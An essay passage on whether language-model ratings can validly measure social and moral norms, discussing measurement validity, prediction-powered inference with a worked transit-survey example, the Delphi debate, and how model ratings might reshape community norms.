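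Text has the same problem, because people who write a lot count for more. Surveys have skewed samples too, and the survey of 90 societies included many students, but survey researchers know who answered and can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Nobody can do that for billions of words by mostly unknown authors. Naming a community in the prompt helps only if the training text contains enough good information about that community.

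A deeper objection is that the check is circular. Researchers judge a model's ratings by comparing them with human ratings, although it is uncertain how well human ratings measure norms. Suppose that the true strength of a norm is a quantity, that human ratings correlate with it at *h*, and that the model's ratings correlate with the human ones at *m*. The correlation between the model's ratings and the norm must then lie between

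*mh* − √((1 − *m*²)(1 − *h*²)) and *mh* + √((1 − *m*²)(1 − *h*²)).

If *m* is 0.95 and *h* is 0.7, the range is 0.44 to 0.89. The model might be much worse than the survey at measuring the norm, or considerably better, and we can't tell which from their agreement. If *h* is 0.9, the range narrows to 0.72 to 0.99. With better evidence about human ratings, we can therefore learn more about the model from the same agreement.

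Some circularity is unavoidable at the start, as it was with thermometers, but human ratings do have independent support. Krupka and Weber's ratings, for example, helped predict how other people divided money. Most of this support comes from laboratory games, though, rather than everyday settings such as buses or funerals. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores that use arrests as a proxy for crime, but this would not show that arrests are a good proxy.

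Surveys and models may both be biased toward respectable answers. If people give such answers to researchers, they probably write respectable things in public too, and a model trained on their writing would agree with the survey because it shares the bias. Agreement between several models adds little evidence, because their errors are correlated. Better evidence would come from observing conduct, for example by staging violations and counting rebukes. If a model's ratings predicted rebukes better than a survey did, that would be a reason to trust the model where the two disagree.

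### Treating the rating as a measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend this approach to generative AI. They adapt a framework from political science that separates four things researchers often run together. Applied to Route A, where most riders privately approve of standing up but few realise that others do too, the four are:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by "the norm about giving up seats".
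2. The systematised concept is one explicit version of it, such as the share of regular riders who believe that most other riders think one ought to stand.
3. The instrument is the exact prompt, the version of the model, and the rule for turning its answers into a number.
4. The measurement is the number itself, say 40%.

Someone who objects that private approval matters more is disputing the second step, while someone who objects that the prompt was ambiguous is disputing the third. Keeping the steps separate lets bus riders join the argument about what to measure without knowing about prompts. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The BERT study mostly fits this description, since it does not explain why distance along a direction in BERT should correspond to any of the study's definitions.

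Jacobs and Wallach divide the evaluation of a measurement into reliability and seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to moral ratings, using Delphi where its failures are instructive, although it is much older than current models:

| Aspect | Question about a rating | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do similar questions get similar ratings? | Delphi called practising drums "okay" at 12:15pm and "rude" at 12:30pm |
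| Face validity | Does the rating look plausible? | Delphi called genocide "okay" if it creates jobs |
| Content validity | Does it cover the norm, and nothing else? | Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same norm? | Current models agree well with American averages, but poorly with differences between societies |
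| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | BERT's scale may partly run from unpleasant to pleasant |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | Current models expect more gossip and confrontation than people do |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about norms? | Current models reproduce the finding that societies differ, but make the differences too small |
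| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | This depends on the use |

No fixed threshold makes a model's rating a fair measurement of norms. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that researchers have to examine it again for every new use. A rating that is good enough for choosing survey questions may be far too weak for deciding which passengers to fine. Wallach and colleagues also argue that comparing a system with labelled data is not enough, because it tests only one narrow kind of validity.

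### Correcting a model with a small survey

Averaging a model's answers to the same question removes only random error. If the model is always half a point too strict, the average of a thousand answers will be too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other systems' output, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

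A small survey can correct this. In 2023 the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and his colleagues proposed a general method called prediction-powered inference. Its simplest form resembles an older technique from survey sampling. A model rates all *N* scenarios of interest, people rate a random sample of *n* of them, and researchers add the average difference between people and model to the model's overall average:

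corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

Here *f* is the model's rating of a scenario and *y* is people's rating. The first sum covers all *N* scenarios and the second covers only the sample.

Suppose a transit agency wants to know how acceptable riders find 2,000 kinds of behaviour on average, on the scale from 1 to 6. A model rates all of them, and its average is 3.10. The agency then surveys riders about 100 of them chosen at random. On those 100, the riders average 3.60 and the model averages 3.20. The model was too strict by 0.40 in the sample, so the corrected average for all 2,000 is 3.10 + 0.40 = 3.50.

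The survey alone would have given 3.60. The corrected figure is more precise if the model's errors vary less than riders' ratings do. If riders' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 across scenarios, and the differences between riders' and the model's ratings have one of 0.5, the standard error is 1.2/√100 = 0.12 for the survey alone and 0.5/√100 = 0.05 for the corrected average. To get the same precision without the model, the agency would need riders' ratings of roughly 576 kinds of behaviour.

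The corrected average is still correct on average if the model is useless, but it may be less precise than the survey alone. A refined version avoids most of that loss by giving a poor model less weight. When *N* is large and the model's ratings correlate with people's at *r*, the best weight reduces the sampling variance to 1 − *r*² times that of the survey alone. With a correlation of 0.95, a sample of 100 people gives about the same precision as a survey of 1,000 people alone. With a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of how current models compare societies on a given scenario, it gives the precision of only about 110, so the method saves little money where surveys are scarcest.

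It can also fail outright:

- The sample may not be random. If the agency surveys riders only about familiar behaviour, where the model does well, the correction will be too small.
- The developer may have trained the model on the surveyed scenarios. Its errors will then be smaller in the sample than elsewhere.
- Errors may cancel between groups. If the model is half a point too strict for young riders and half a point too lenient for an equal number of old ones, the average error is zero and the correction does nothing. The agency would need a separate sample for each group.
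- The survey may ask the wrong question. On Route A, riders' own views differ widely from their beliefs about one another's views, and the correction moves the model towards whichever the survey collects.
- The norm or the model may change after the survey, which makes the old correction wrong.

Even when the method works, it corrects an average over many scenarios and does not show that the rating of any particular scenario is right. But a model used this way assists a measurement without replacing it. The result is as valid as the human ratings, but no more so, and the circularity therefore adds no new problem.

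### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi had no such correction, and the public could ask it anything. Talat, Blix and colleagues criticized its first version in 2021 and restated their objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that such a model at best reproduces the answers one would get by polling the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. They add that anyone who offers it as a new way of describing opinion should compare it with surveys, ethnographies and experiments, as they would any other method.

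*A Word on Machine Ethics* also denies that Delphi only describes norms. Its answers are verdicts such as "it's wrong", which imply how people ought to act. Since these verdicts come from what most people said, the system in effect treats the common view as the correct one. The paper calls this the tyranny of the mean. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to its real weight. The paper replies that morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no answer that anyone can check. Majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma people, for example, and averaging does not make those prejudices right. Moral views improve when people argue with one another, which they cannot do with an average.

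Jiang and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981 without endorsing them. They say they do not make the further argument needed to get from "most people think this" to "everyone should accept this." They advise against using Delphi for real decisions but concede that people might treat such a system as an authority.

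The comparison with the World Values Survey is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", from prescriptive ones, such as "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers are prescriptive. They do not name a population or a date, and "it's wrong" could stand for a view held by 55% of people or by 99%. Delphi's training data also do not come from a sample of each country's population, which the World Values Survey tries to obtain.

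But a system can predict moral judgements without prescribing them, and the critics go too far if they deny this. "About 80% of American adults would call this rude" is a prediction about people, and it can be true even if they are mistaken about what is rude. The objection about the ox is also weaker here, because there is a fact about what riders on a given route think, even if there is no fact about morality for an average to approach. Jiang and colleagues come closer to this position in the 2025 version of the Delphi paper, where they now describe the system as predicting the judgements of US participants.

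The two sides also disagree about whether conflicting judgements can support a consistent verdict. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral framework, unlike a description, cannot contain conflicting views. Jiang and colleagues reply that philosophers often start from inconsistent intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They admit that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in this way, so their reply is a better defence of a possible future system than of Delphi. Either way, a measurement of norms should preserve the conflicting judgements.

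Describing norms can turn into enforcing them even when researchers intend otherwise. Schramowski and colleagues write that language models do not show what is actually right and should not give advice, yet the same paper uses BERT's moral scores to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. The filter removes any possible next word that would push the text's score below a threshold, as long as enough other words remain. With a threshold of zero, it reduced the estimated chance of at least one toxic passage in a batch written without a prompt from 43% to 7%. But most of their online participants approved of eating meat, and BERT's score for it is below even the most lenient threshold they tried, −0.5. Such an error does little harm in a table of scores, but it could restrict what a system writes when the scores are used as a filter.

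### Ratings that change the norm

A rating can influence people without prescribing anything. Jiang and colleagues are right that one can report common moral beliefs without intending to change anyone's mind, but the report may still change minds or conduct, as the experiment in Riyadh showed. Delphi's public demonstration received over four million questions, and current chat models reach far more people.

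Such influence can help if the rating is right, as with the posters on Route A. Rai and colleagues warn that a wrong rating could create pluralistic ignorance.

The city with two communities shows a less obvious danger. Suppose everyone consults a model that rates staying seated at 2.3, and each community's average moves a tenth of the way towards that figure every year. After ten years, about 35% of the original distance remains:

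| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Larger community's average | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Smaller community's average | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| City's average | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Model's error for the smaller community | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The smaller community has lost most of what made its norm different. The city's average has not changed, so a survey that reports only the average would not show the change. A survey of each community would show that the model had become much more accurate, but only because the people have changed. A new model trained on what these people now write would learn the narrower range of norms as if it had always existed.

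The rate of a tenth a year is invented, and real people may hardly move, especially if they care more about their neighbours' opinion than about a chatbot's. Jacobs and Wallach give a real example of a measure that changed what it measured. When school districts judged teachers by a score based on pupils' test results, some teachers began to teach to the test.

Researchers could look for the same effect in norms by showing a model's ratings to randomly chosen members of a community and not to others, then surveying both groups over several years. They would have to start soon, while they can still find people who have not asked a chatbot about their community's norms.
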